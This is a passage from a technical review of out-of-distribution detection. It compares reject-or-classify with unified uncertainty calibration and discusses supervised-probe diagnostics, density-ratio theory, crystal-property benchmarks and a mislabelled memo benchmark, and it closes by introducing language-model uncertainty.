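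Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain why pulling features towards a class need not help. They leave the network unchanged and move the features of test images towards regions where training features are concentrated, so their experiments bear on centre loss only by analogy. If this movement raises an in-domain image's similarity to its nearest class from 5 to 6 and an OOD image's from 4 to 7, both images look more typical, but the OOD image now looks more typical than the in-domain one. The change in AUROC equals the share of pairs of in-domain and OOD images that the movement puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. In their experiments, a rule that improved the AUROC on held-out data from one source reduced it on the target benchmarks.

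## Turning a rough score into a decision, 2023

A score used on its own only has to rank inputs, but a working classifier must combine it with the class probabilities to decide whether to give a label or decline to answer. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz take the score as given and study how to combine the two.

The paper says that estimating the entire in-domain density is "not necessary—nor feasible" and that simpler estimates suffice, but it gives no proof, citation or experiment to support this. Its tests include no density model of the input images, so the results can't show whether one would have done better. The minimax bounds support "not feasible" for inputs with many dimensions and little structure, and level-set theory supports "not necessary" for an alarm with a fixed threshold. Neither shows that a particular simple score is good enough.

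The simpler estimates they list are the negative maximum logit, the Mahalanobis distance, the average distance to the nearest neighbours, the disagreement within an ensemble, and ASH, which sets most of a network's features to zero and the rest to a constant. They note that the maximum logit often makes a network look more certain as inputs move far from the training data. Distances avoid this but take more computation or memory. Because of feature collapse, they see value in building a score from scratch instead of on a classifier's features.

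### Reject or classify

The usual way to combine a score with a classifier is a rule called reject-or-classify. It rejects an input x if its score u(x) is at least the threshold θ, and otherwise returns the classifier's probabilities. A common choice for θ is the 95th percentile of scores on held-out in-domain inputs.

They credit the rule to C.-K. Chow, who studied rejection in 1957 and 1970, but his rule used a different quantity. According to *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), it rejects an input when the highest class probability is too low. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call this ambiguity rejection and distinguish it from novelty rejection, which applies to inputs unlike the training data. Chow's rule would reject the blurred dog, while a threshold on a distance would reject the screwdriver.

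Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz criticize reject-or-classify for three reasons. First, the score and the class probabilities don't influence each other, so if the score is wrong, the rule may reject a dog that is easy to classify. Hendrickx and colleagues also warn that a rejector that shares no information with the classifier often performs worse than it could. Second, the rule's probability of "unfamiliar" is always either 0 or 1. Third, the score and the logits may have different units, and the score may grow too slowly to outweigh the logits on OOD inputs.

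The third complaint doesn't really apply to reject-or-classify, because a percentile threshold depends only on the order of the scores. The score's units matter only when it is compared with the logits.

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, show why the two should compete. They derive the best rule for the case where both distributions are known. If a wrong label on an in-domain input costs 1, the rule rejects x when

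r(x) + a · π/(1 − π) · p<sub>out</sub>(x)/p(x) > b

Here r(x) is the chance that the best possible classifier mislabels x, π is the share of OOD inputs, a is the extra penalty for labelling an OOD input instead of rejecting it, and b is the penalty for rejecting an in-domain input. Suppose π = 0.05, a = 1 and b = 0.3. A density ratio of 5 then contributes 0.26. If r(x) is 0.10, the sum is 0.36 and the rule rejects the input, but if r(x) is 0.01, the sum is 0.27 and the rule accepts it.

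Squaring the ratio would keep the order the same but make the rule reject both inputs, so the order alone is no longer enough. Knowing the whole in-domain density wouldn't be enough either, because the rule also needs p<sub>out</sub>. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) derive a rule of the same form in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* and note that nobody can apply it directly, since the OOD distribution is unknown.

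The best score also depends on what the decision is for. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) compared fourteen methods on data sets where several people had labelled each image. Ranking the methods by how well they detected OOD inputs gave a very different order from ranking them by how well they identified regret, the part of a model's error that a perfect predictor would avoid. The density ratio, the ideal score for OOD detection, does not reflect how serious a wrong prediction would be.

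### An extra class for unfamiliar inputs

Unified uncertainty calibration (U2C) turns rejection into one more class. For a classifier with C classes, it works as follows:

1. Take labelled in-domain inputs that the network did not train on, and compute u(x) for each.
2. Find the 95th percentile θ of these scores.
3. Relabel the 5% of inputs with scores above θ as class C + 1, whatever they show.
4. Keep the network fixed and learn a non-linear function T that turns u(x) into an extra logit, by minimising the usual classification loss on the relabelled data.
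5. For a new input, append T(u(x)) to the C logits and convert all C + 1 numbers into probabilities.

Before these steps, the method divides the original logits by a constant, chosen to make the classifier's confidence match its accuracy.

Suppose the logits for "dog" and "cat" are 2 and 0, which on their own give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If the calibrated score T(u(x)) is 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.67 for "dog", 0.09 for "cat" and 0.24 for "unfamiliar". If the score is 5, the probabilities are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.95. "Dog" is 7.4 times as probable as "cat" in both cases.

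U2C rejects an input when its calibrated score exceeds the largest logit, so the threshold varies by input. The score and the class probabilities now influence each other. For example, with logits of 8 and 0, a calibrated score of 5 gives "unfamiliar" a probability of only 0.05.

An earlier method, *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), also appended a logit for unfamiliar inputs. It computed this logit from the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features, and multiplied it by a constant to match the other logits. U2C accepts any score and learns a curve instead of a constant.

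The formula for the probabilities shows what the method adds to the original score. The log-odds of "unfamiliar" against all known classes together are

T(u(x)) − log Σ<sub>c</sub> exp(ℓ<sub>c</sub>)

The second term, including its minus sign, is the energy score. Ranking inputs by their probability of being unfamiliar therefore means ranking them by the sum of the calibrated u and the energy score. This helps if the energy score works on the given network, but on some networks it does worse than chance.

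The relabelling also limits what T can learn, because the new label depends only on whether an input's score exceeds θ. If T could take any shape, it would fit these labels best by being extremely low below θ and extremely high above it, which would reproduce reject-or-classify. U2C gives graded probabilities only to the extent that T is too smooth to do this.

### Where the two rules disagree

The theoretical results compare the two rules on the inputs where their decisions differ. Let B be the set of inputs that only U2C rejects, and C the set that only reject-or-classify rejects. On OOD inputs, switching to U2C lowers the error rate by

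P<sub>out</sub>(B) − P<sub>out</sub>(C)

On in-domain inputs, U2C lowers the error rate relative to reject-or-classify by the share of inputs that lie in C and are correctly classified by the network, minus the same share for B. The formula therefore implies that many in-domain inputs in C would favour U2C, since it gives them a label while reject-or-classify wrongly rejects them. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, whose formula this is, write instead that such inputs would favour reject-or-classify.

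These formulas hold for any distributions because they only count errors, but they don't give the number of OOD inputs in B or C. Inputs in B have low logits and moderate scores, while those in C have high scores but even higher logits. Suppose a picture of a screwdriver gets logits of 20 and 0 and a calibrated score of 5. Reject-or-classify rejects it if θ is below 5, but U2C labels it a dog with near certainty. For a linear classifier with two classes, a score that grows faster than the logits would limit such cases.

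A second result is that reject-or-classify has an infinite negative log-likelihood (the average of −log of the probability given to the correct answer) as soon as it rejects one in-domain input, because it gives the true label a probability of zero. U2C's probabilities are never exactly zero, so its value stays finite. This is a weak argument for U2C in particular, because reject-or-classify would also avoid the infinity if it reserved 1% of the probability for the other answers.

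### Results on ImageNet

The main experiments used a ResNet-50 and split ImageNet's validation images in half, one half for fitting θ and T and the other for testing. The table shows error rates in percent, with reject-or-classify before the arrow and U2C after it. Rejecting an image of a known class and labeling an OOD image both count as errors.

| Test images | Maximum logit | ASH | Mahalanobis | kNN |
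|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, test half | 25.2 → 25.4 | 25.8 → 25.8 | 34.1 → 33.6 | 27.4 → 27.1 |
| ImageNet-C (corrupted) | 67.7 → 68.2 | 69.7 → 69.9 | 77.1 → 77.3 | 72.7 → 73.7 |
| NINCO (near-OOD) | 77.2 → 75.0 | 67.6 → 66.2 | 30.8 → 30.4 | 73.3 → 68.2 |
| SSB-hard (near-OOD) | 84.8 → 83.1 | 83.2 → 82.1 | 47.2 → 47.2 | 87.1 → 85.1 |
| iNaturalist (far-OOD) | 51.8 → 48.3 | 15.9 → 15.7 | 16.5 → 14.3 | 58.5 → 51.1 |
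| Texture (far-OOD) | 52.9 → 50.0 | 16.3 → 16.6 | 28.0 → 24.9 | 10.5 → 9.3 |
| OpenImage-O (far-OOD) | 58.6 → 55.3 | 34.6 → 33.3 | 21.5 → 19.6 | 55.3 → 49.4 |

U2C lowered the error in most OOD tests, but the choice of score mattered far more. Averaged over the five OOD data sets, U2C lowered the error by 4.3 points with kNN and by less with the other scores. With reject-or-classify, the average error ranged from 29% with Mahalanobis to 65% with the maximum logit.

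The calibration error, roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, also fell in most tests. With kNN, it fell from 7.3 to 6.5 points on the ImageNet test half and from 19.6 to 14.6 on iNaturalist. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic versions of known objects, it rose from 54.5 to 57.4.

Part of the gain may come from rejecting more inputs. If the score is the negative maximum logit and T is increasing, U2C rejects exactly the images whose maximum logit lies below some fixed value. Reject-or-classify does the same, so the two methods can differ only in their threshold. Consistent with this, errors with the maximum-logit score fell on every OOD data set and rose slightly on every in-domain one. Reject-or-classify with a slightly lower percentile might have produced the same changes.

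The Mahalanobis column needs particular caution because its error rose from 24.9% on the half used for fitting to 34.1% on the test half, while the errors for the other scores changed by less than one point. The detector must have rejected at least 9% of the new in-domain images, not the intended 5%. The class means or the covariance matrix were probably fitted to the first half, which would make those images look too typical and the threshold too low. With a lower threshold, the detector also rejects more OOD images, so the low OOD errors in this column partly result from extra false alarms.

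Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz also tried a linear T, to show the importance of a non-linear one. With ASH, the linear version raised the error on iNaturalist from 15.9% to 50.3% and on Texture from 16.3% to 51.8%. But with the other three scores, its average OOD error was lower than the non-linear version's. For kNN, it reduced the error on iNaturalist from 58.5% to 34.9% but raised it on Texture from 10.5% to 26.7%. A linear T can't approximate a sharp threshold, so it departs further from reject-or-classify, which can lower or raise the error. The non-linear version is the safer choice, but these results don't show that it is generally more accurate.

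### What calibration can repair

Calibration can put a score on the same scale as the logits. Distances between feature vectors of length 1 never exceed 2, so an uncalibrated distance could never outweigh a logit of 20. T can stretch the distances and make them grow faster where needed, but it is fitted only to scores in the validation set. A screwdriver's score may lie far above all of them, where the kind of curve chosen, rather than any data, determines T's value.

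Calibration can't correct a score that ranks inputs in the wrong order, because the training labels for T come from the score itself. Suppose we used the negative log-likelihood from Glow, the density model that assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to the photographs it was trained on. U2C would relabel the 5% of photographs with the lowest likelihoods and learn to reject images like them. Nothing in the validation set would indicate that very high likelihoods are suspicious too, so U2C could detect the house numbers only through the logits.

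The results for a vision transformer, ViT-B-16, illustrate this limit. With ASH, reject-or-classify labeled 91% to 94% of the images in each of the five OOD data sets above, hardly better than rejecting 5% at random. U2C reduced the error on Texture from 92.2% to 82.3%, but raised it on SSB-hard from 93.0% to 96.6%.

### Rare dogs as stand-ins for screwdrivers

U2C is fitted without OOD inputs, so it uses the most atypical 5% of in-domain inputs in their place. If the validation set contains a few photographs of a very rare breed of dog, U2C may relabel them as unfamiliar even if the network classifies every one correctly. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning*, Miao, Pang and colleagues (2023) describe the same problem in data with very unequal class sizes, where existing detectors treat images from rare classes as OOD.

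Other methods keep the true labels of atypical inputs and use them to correct the classifier's confidence. In *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023) examined 504 ImageNet models and compared images that had similar confidence but different distances to their nearest neighbours. In over 80% of the models, accuracy differed significantly between the most and least typical images, and models tended to be more overconfident on the least typical ones. One of their corrections estimates densities, but it avoids the curse of dimensionality by using only two numbers, the confidence and a measure of closeness to the neighbours.

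Yuksekgonul and colleagues multiply the log-probabilities by a quadratic function of an input's atypicality and add a constant for each class. On photographs of skin conditions, this correction improved accuracy and calibration for every skin-tone group without using skin-tone labels. A method that relabels atypical inputs might instead learn to reject patients from the groups with the fewest photographs. But a correction fitted only to known classes does not help with the screwdriver, which belongs to none of them.

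The 5% figure is also a guess about how common OOD inputs are. Suppose the stand-ins resembled OOD inputs perfectly, and U2C gave an input a 0.95 probability of being unfamiliar. If only one input in a thousand were OOD in practice, Bayes' rule would reduce that probability to about 0.25. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) instead rescales the probabilities of an unknown class so that their average matches an estimate from the training data, without reordering the inputs. The estimate is based on how many classes occur only once. With thousands of cats and dogs and no other class, it would be zero, even though the screwdriver could still appear.

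*Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) creates different stand-ins by training extra networks with part of the training data left out and treating that part as OOD. It then tunes the detector to work well on average over several such splits. This avoids using a score to choose its own training labels, but it is still a conjecture that the learned boundary matches the one between in-domain and real OOD inputs.

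## Tests against classifiers that have seen the outliers, 2025 to 2026

U2C, like most of the detectors before it, learns only from in-domain inputs. Such a detector can miss a picture of a screwdriver for two reasons, which its AUROC does not distinguish. The network may map the screwdriver to the same features as an in-domain picture of a dog, so that no score computed from those features could detect it, or the features may differ in a direction to which the score gives little weight. In 2025 and 2026, several papers separated these causes with a supervised probe, a classifier trained on labelled in-domain and OOD features.

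### What a supervised probe measures

The test has four steps:

1. Keep the network fixed, and compute the features of a set of in-domain inputs and a set of OOD inputs.
2. Train a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to tell the two sets apart.
3. Measure the classifier's AUROC on inputs it did not train on.
4. Compare this with the AUROC of a detector fitted only to in-domain features.

If A<sub>det</sub> is the detector's AUROC and A<sub>probe</sub> the probe's, the detector's error splits into two parts:

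1 − A<sub>det</sub> = (1 − A<sub>probe</sub>) + (A<sub>probe</sub> − A<sub>det</sub>)

The first part is information that the probe could not extract from the features, and the second is information in the features that the detector does not use. If the detector scores 0.75 and the probe scores 0.95, the first part is 0.05 and the second is 0.20.

The second part can be large even if the detector models the in-domain features perfectly. Suppose a network has 512 features that are independent and standard normal for in-domain inputs. OOD inputs differ only in the first feature, whose mean is 2 instead of 0. A probe trained on enough examples learns to use only that feature, and its AUROC is 0.92. The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up the squares of all 512 features. The shift raises this sum by 4 on average, but the difference between the sums of two random inputs has a standard deviation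 of about 45, so the AUROC is only 0.54.

A distance that used only the first feature would reach 0.86. It would still score below the probe because it treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual, while the probe has learned that the OOD inputs lie on the positive side. The in-domain data doesn't show which of the 512 features matters or on which side of the mean the OOD inputs lie.

A probe can't serve as a detector because it needs examples of the OOD inputs. A linear probe also doesn't set a strict upper limit on how well a detector can perform. If the OOD features surround the in-domain ones like a ring around a disc, no straight boundary separates them, but distance from the centre separates them perfectly.

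### Missing information and irrelevant directions

Li, Lu and colleagues applied this design to ImageNet in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They used two ResNets and two vision transformers, and trained a linear probe for each of three OOD data sets. One was ImageNet-OOD, a near-OOD set of images from ImageNet-21K categories outside the known classes. On the harder sets, even the probe could not cleanly separate the two groups. Li and colleagues call the probe's remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong for a linear probe, as the ring example shows.

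A smaller experiment shows how such an error arises. A ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) classified them with 95% accuracy. Dogs served as the OOD inputs. Their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537. This is feature collapse in an ordinary network, and it occurs because nothing in the training required the network to tell cats from dogs.

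To measure the second part of the error, Li and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on in-domain and OOD features together and computed the Mahalanobis score on only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the best AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and closed nearly the whole gap to the probe in the two vision transformers. The information was present in these networks, but irrelevant directions obscured it, as the other 511 features did in the example above.

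The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM try to discount irrelevant directions using only in-domain features. With the vision transformers, they performed little or no better than the plain distance on ImageNet-OOD. The useful directions also depended on the OOD data, so choosing them in advance requires guessing which OOD inputs will appear. With the smaller transformer, the 32 directions chosen with the help of ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that set but made it significantly worse on textures and on iNaturalist's plants and animals.

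Another problem with scores computed from the logits is that they also rise when the label is ambiguous. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, and logit scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, the networks classified many pictures of striped textures with confidence, so the scores did no better than chance on them. Across 14 models and the three OOD sets, four common logit scores missed over 60% of OOD images on average. Adding a normalised Mahalanobis score to the highest class probability helped some models on textures, but did not clearly help on the other two sets.

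Larger networks keep more information. But even with features from DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet images, the probe's error on ImageNet-OOD stayed above 5%, and the best of six detectors did worse than the probe. Higher classification accuracy doesn't reliably improve detection either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 models and found that detection performance, averaged over 21 detectors, first rose and then fell as in-domain accuracy increased.

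Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) report more encouraging results in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. They kept pretrained networks fixed and fitted two detectors to unlabelled in-domain features. The first was a Mahalanobis distance to a single overall mean. The second, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features and compares how steep and how curved the log-density is around an input. Across 59 pairings of networks and tasks, both detectors improved with better networks, and the difference between them became negligible. With CIFAR-100 as in-domain data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, ReSCOPED reached 0.943 on features from DINOv3-L, close to the 0.944 that Ren and colleagues got with a fine-tuned vision transformer.

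This suggests that the choice of detector matters less when the features are good. But Barkley and colleagues compared the two detectors with each other and not with a probe, so both may be missing the same information.

### Detection depends on a ratio of densities

A more basic objection is that in-domain data alone does not determine the best score for detecting OOD inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best detector ranks inputs by the density ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x). Li and colleagues derive the same ratio from Bayes' rule, since the odds that x is OOD equal this ratio times a constant, and point out that knowing the in-domain density p(x) does not determine the ratio. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, therefore defend the likelihood ratio as a principled method in its own right, whereas other work had presented it as a fix for density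 models.

Li and colleagues illustrate the point with an example in which each input is a single number, x. In-domain inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. The ratio of the OOD density to the in-domain density is exp(2x − 2), which grows with x, so the best detector flags the largest values. Its AUROC is 0.92. A detector that uses the true in-domain density also flags very negative values, because the density is low on both sides, and its AUROC is 0.86. If the detector instead uses a wrong model of the data, a normal distribution with mean −1, the fit is worse but the AUROC rises to 0.92. As the model's mean moves towards minus infinity, its fit becomes arbitrarily bad and the AUROC approaches the best possible value.

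The wrong model does well here only because its mean happens to be shifted away from the OOD inputs. If the OOD mean were −2 instead of 2, the model with mean −1 would have an AUROC of 0.5, while the true density would still have 0.86. An accurate density is therefore safer when we don't know which side the OOD inputs lie on, even though it isn't the best choice for either side.

Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real features. They fitted the mixture of normal distributions behind the Mahalanobis score to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, then gradually blended its shared covariance matrix with the identity matrix. The likelihood of the in-domain features fell, while the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose throughout. At the end, the score ranks inputs mainly by their Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean.

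An explanation comes from Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*. If OOD features are shifted by Δ<sub>j</sub> along a direction in which the in-domain variance is λ<sub>j</sub>, the shift adds

- Δ<sub>j</sub>²/λ<sub>j</sub> to the squared Mahalanobis distance
- Δ<sub>j</sub>² to the squared Euclidean distance

Suppose one direction has a variance of 100, 99 others each have a variance of 1, and the OOD features have moved by 20, or two standard deviations, along the first. The Mahalanobis distance gives all 100 directions the same weight, and its AUROC is 0.58. The Euclidean distance depends almost entirely on the first direction, and its AUROC is about 0.85. If the features had instead moved by two standard deviations along one of the other directions, the Mahalanobis AUROC would still be 0.58, and the Euclidean AUROC would be barely above chance.

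Replacing the covariance matrix with the identity thus assumes that OOD inputs differ in the directions where in-domain inputs already vary a lot. This assumption often holds. In four tests by Balachandran, the 10% of directions with the largest variance accounted for 86% to 94% of the shift. These tests used 77 measurements of how a network reacts when parts of it are switched off, not the features themselves. On the same kind of data, fully replacing the covariance matrix with the identity raised the AUROC in four of six tests, by up to 0.08, and lowered it in the other two.

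### Why disagreement fades as data grow

Li and colleagues argue that the mutual information between a label and the weights, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, can't measure whether an input is OOD. Although it does not depend directly on where the inputs lie, it measures uncertainty about which known class to choose. With unlimited in-domain data, only one setting of the weights would remain plausible, and the mutual information would be zero for every input, including OOD inputs such as screwdrivers.

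They tested this with a linear layer that classified ResNet-18 features as airplanes, dogs or trucks. They represented epistemic uncertainty with a normal distribution over the layer's weights. As they added training images, this distribution narrowed and detection got worse, until detection was close to that of a single network with fixed weights.

How well the argument holds depends on the model. A linear layer on fixed features has few parameters, so enough in-domain data determines its output everywhere. A more flexible model can stay uncertain away from the data, as in Young's two-input problem. Distances don't have the linear layer's weakness, because more training data can bring the nearest example closer to an input outside the in-domain region, but never closer than the region's edge.

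### Near-chance detection on crystals

Nearly all of these tests used image classifiers. Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *MOOD*, instead used networks that predict a physical property of a crystal from its atomic structure. Materials scientists use such predictions to decide which candidates are worth an expensive simulation or experiment, and they deliberately look for candidates unlike the known ones. These networks output one number instead of class probabilities, so nothing in training pushes them to sort their features into classes.

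The benchmark divides each data set by a fixed rule, such as whether a material contains oxygen or whether its crystals are cubic. The network trains on 90% of the larger group, which is the in-domain data, and the smaller group supplies the OOD inputs. Combining five properties, four network architectures and 15 rules gives 264 usable settings. Yu and colleagues trained the networks with three random seeds.

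All 15 detectors did little better than chance. The best, cosine similarity to the closest training example, had a mean AUROC of 0.531. A normalising flow scored 0.520, a kernel density estimate over the features 0.518, a nearest-neighbour distance 0.512 and the one-class SVM 0.496. The linear probe averaged only 0.543, and a probe with two hidden layers did no better.

These averages combine tasks with very different results. The table's last column shows the number of settings in which the linear probe beat all 100 probes trained on shuffled labels (p < 0.01).

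| Property | Linear probe | Mean of 15 detectors | Cosine similarity | Settings with a significant probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.599 | 0.522 | 0.569 | 16 of 56 |
| Shear modulus | 0.600 | 0.524 | 0.560 | 16 of 60 |
| Bulk modulus | 0.494 | 0.504 | 0.505 | 0 of 60 |
| Perovskite formation energy | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0 of 36 |
| Phonon frequency | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.506 | at most 1 of 52 |

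Yu and colleagues call a task a method bottleneck if the probe finds a signal that the detectors miss, which they define as a mean AUROC for the probe of at least 0.55 that exceeds the mean of the 15 detectors by at least 0.05. They call a task an encoder bottleneck if the probe's mean AUROC is below 0.55. In that case the probe finds no signal either, so a better detector on the same features would be unlikely to help. By these definitions, the first two tasks are method bottlenecks and the other three are encoder bottlenecks.

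The first label depends on what the probe is compared with. Against cosine similarity alone, the probe's lead shrinks to 0.031 for the refractive index and 0.040 for the shear modulus, and both tasks become "mixed". The encoder labels don't change, because they depend only on the probe. Labelling whole tasks also hides that the probe found a significant signal in only 32 of the 116 settings in the first two, with an AUROC close to 1 in some of them. In most of the other 84, the features seem to hold as little usable information as in the encoder bottlenecks.

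Yu and colleagues offer a physical explanation. The refractive index depends strongly on which elements a material contains, so a network that predicts it has to keep that information. The bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, depends mostly on density and average bond stiffness, so a network can predict it without keeping information about composition or symmetry. The comparison with the shear modulus supports this, because the bulk and shear modulus data sets both contain 10,987 materials and use the same 15 rules.

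In the three encoder-bottleneck tasks, the probe stayed near chance even when the two groups differed substantially in chemical composition. It is surprising that up to 256 features would hold no decodable information about whether a crystal contains oxygen. Running the probe on an untrained network would show whether training removed that information.

The networks were often as accurate on OOD materials as on in-domain ones. For the ALIGNN architecture, the mean error on the bulk modulus was 0.060 in-domain and 0.061 on OOD materials. In 111 of the 264 settings, the OOD error was no higher than the in-domain error. In the other 153, detection was better when the ratio of OOD error to in-domain error was higher. For cosine similarity, a doubling of this ratio was associated with an AUROC about 0.18 higher, and the ratio explained 45% of the variation in AUROC. An engineer can't use this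 relationship to predict whether a detector will work, because calculating the OOD error requires the true properties of the OOD materials.

### A trained class labelled as an outlier

Dividing a data set by a rule doesn't ensure that the smaller group is atypical. Yu and colleagues note that highly symmetric crystals tend to lie near the centre of the training distribution, even when the rule classifies them as OOD. Balachandran describes a more extreme case, in which the supposed OOD inputs belonged to the training data.

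One detector switches off random groups of a transformer's attention heads 25 times and records how the features of a document change. It summarises the changes in 77 numbers and uses them to compute a Mahalanobis distance. Its AUROC was 0.326 on a collection of scanned documents with memos as the OOD class. A supervised probe on the same 77 numbers separated memos from the other documents perfectly.

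The network had trained on memos, and the detector had used them as examples of in-domain documents. The detector therefore correctly treated memos as familiar, but the benchmark counted this as an error. Balachandran then deleted the memos from the training data and retrained the network with five random seeds.

| Memos | 77-number detector | Mahalanobis on features | kNN on features | Supervised probe |
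|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the training data | 0.326 | 0.555 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| removed from it | 0.911 | 0.937 | 0.924 | 0.985 |

An AUROC of 0.5 would mean that memos look about as typical as other in-domain documents, and 0.326 means that they look more typical. The AUROC depends on the class. When Balachandran deliberately repeated the mistake with 20 classes or groups of classes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the better of Mahalanobis and kNN had AUROCs from 0.25 to 0.78. Excluding each class or group from the data used to fit the detector, without retraining the network, raised the AUROCs to between 0.81 and 1.00.

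Balachandran turned this pattern into a test for benchmarks. A benchmark is suspect if a probe reaches at least 0.95 while neither Mahalanobis nor kNN reaches 0.65. The test flagged 18 of the 20 settings with deliberate mistakes and one of the 32 correct settings, although all 52 came from only four networks. It also flagged one of 24 standard pairings of image networks and OOD data sets, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as OOD data. That pairing is hard but contains no such mistake. The error in the document benchmark therefore doesn't seem to explain poor near-OOD results on the usual image benchmarks.

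Probe results are harder to interpret because a probe can learn to separate any two groups with different features, memos from letters as easily as dogs from screwdrivers. If a probe separates the groups much better than a detector does, the detector may be missing something, or the "OOD" inputs may be as typical as any others and the detector correctly accepts them.

In 19 correctly built tests, the probe scored between 0.87 and 1.00, and most detectors scored lower. The gap was 0.001 for house numbers with CIFAR-10 as training data, 0.02 to 0.10 for most near-OOD tests, and 0.29 for newsgroup posts about Mac hardware. These gaps are approximate because the probe used the 77 numbers, while the standard detectors used the network's features. In one test, the Mahalanobis distance on the features scored higher than the probe, 0.940 to 0.918.

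Balachandran also withdrew an earlier claim that the gap grows as OOD inputs get closer to the training data. The earlier analysis had used a detector's AUROC to measure closeness, which produced a correlation of −0.79 almost by construction. With an independent measure, the correlation was −0.035.

### Is flagging unusual features the useful task?

The detectors can be defended even if most of this criticism is right. Li and colleagues distinguish OOD detection from anomaly detection, which looks for atypical inputs whether or not the distribution has changed. Measuring distance in feature space is an attempt at anomaly detection. If an engineer needs anomaly detection, the detector is right to accept a typical picture from another source.

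Researchers have not settled on one aim. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, call the task notoriously ill-defined. Earlier work aimed to detect new classes, while more recent work aims to detect inputs on which the model fails, including altered images of known classes. A position paper, *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers*, recommends using detectors to check a system while it runs rather than to recognise new kinds of object.

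The crystal benchmark provides some support for this view. Yu and colleagues used eight detectors to choose which predictions to discard first, and measured how quickly the error on the remaining materials fell. On their scale, discarding at random scores 0 and discarding the worst predictions first scores 1. The detectors scored between 0.14 and 0.37. The isolation forest got 0.35, although its AUROC for telling OOD materials from in-domain ones was only 0.502. Its outlier score evidently contains information about prediction errors but almost none about whether a material is OOD.

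A model also shouldn't reject every OOD input. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Logit scores missed about 95% of the sentence pairs from SNLI, a data set built from image captions. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so BART may well have labelled many of these pairs correctly, in which case rejecting them would have been a mistake.

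Outlier exposure trains a classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when given images from an auxiliary data set. In a test with CIFAR-10, this improved the detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes that were photographed or processed differently.

The defence fails for the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. A dog has the features of an ordinary cat, so it doesn't look unusual. But every label the network can give it is wrong, so a failure detector has to catch it too. On crystals, even the best detector closed only 37% of the gap between random and ideal discarding. In the comparison by Postels and colleagues, DDU's feature density was the worst score for identifying wrong predictions. Detecting failures may be the better goal, but a high AUROC against an OOD data set is no evidence that a score detects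 them.

### What counts against full densities, and what against surrogates

The density-ratio argument applies to both. A nearest-neighbour distance learned from in-domain data contains no more information about p(x | OOD) than a perfect density estimate does. A surrogate for the density is easier to compute but has the same limit.

Several results suggest that estimating a full density is not worth the extra effort. In the ResNet-50 experiment, a better fit to the features made detection worse. On crystals, kernel density estimates and flows did no better than the similarity to a single training example, and on strong pretrained features a diffusion model had almost no advantage over one normal distribution. These tests modelled densities over features. Generative models trained on pixels have a separate problem, because they can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar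 ones.

Even an exact density can reflect differences that don't matter to the user. Li and colleagues imagine a data set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a density that distinguishes breeds makes every dog look far less typical than every cat. For detecting screwdrivers as outliers, a description that distinguishes only the two species would be better.

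The encoder bottlenecks and the dogs with cat features are evidence against both surrogates and densities computed from a classifier's features. They aren't evidence against a density over the original inputs, which retain the difference between outliers and typical inputs. The remedy is to compute the score from a description that retains this difference, which doesn't require a full density. Yu and colleagues suggest running detectors directly on a crystal's composition, which one standard description summarises in 132 numbers. Halving the squared error of a kernel density estimate over those numbers would take about 17 billion times as many materials, while the distance to the nearest known composition can be computed from the materials already in the data set.

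## Distances between the hidden states of language models, 2022 to 2026

A detector for photographs or crystals measures how far a new input lies from a training set that its engineers have. The companies that build large language models usually don't publish their training text, and it is far too large to store and search for every query. A language model also writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a new probability distribution over all possible tokens at each step, so no single set of class probabilities describes the whole answer. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, add that the prompt determines the task, which may be translating, summarizing or answering a question.

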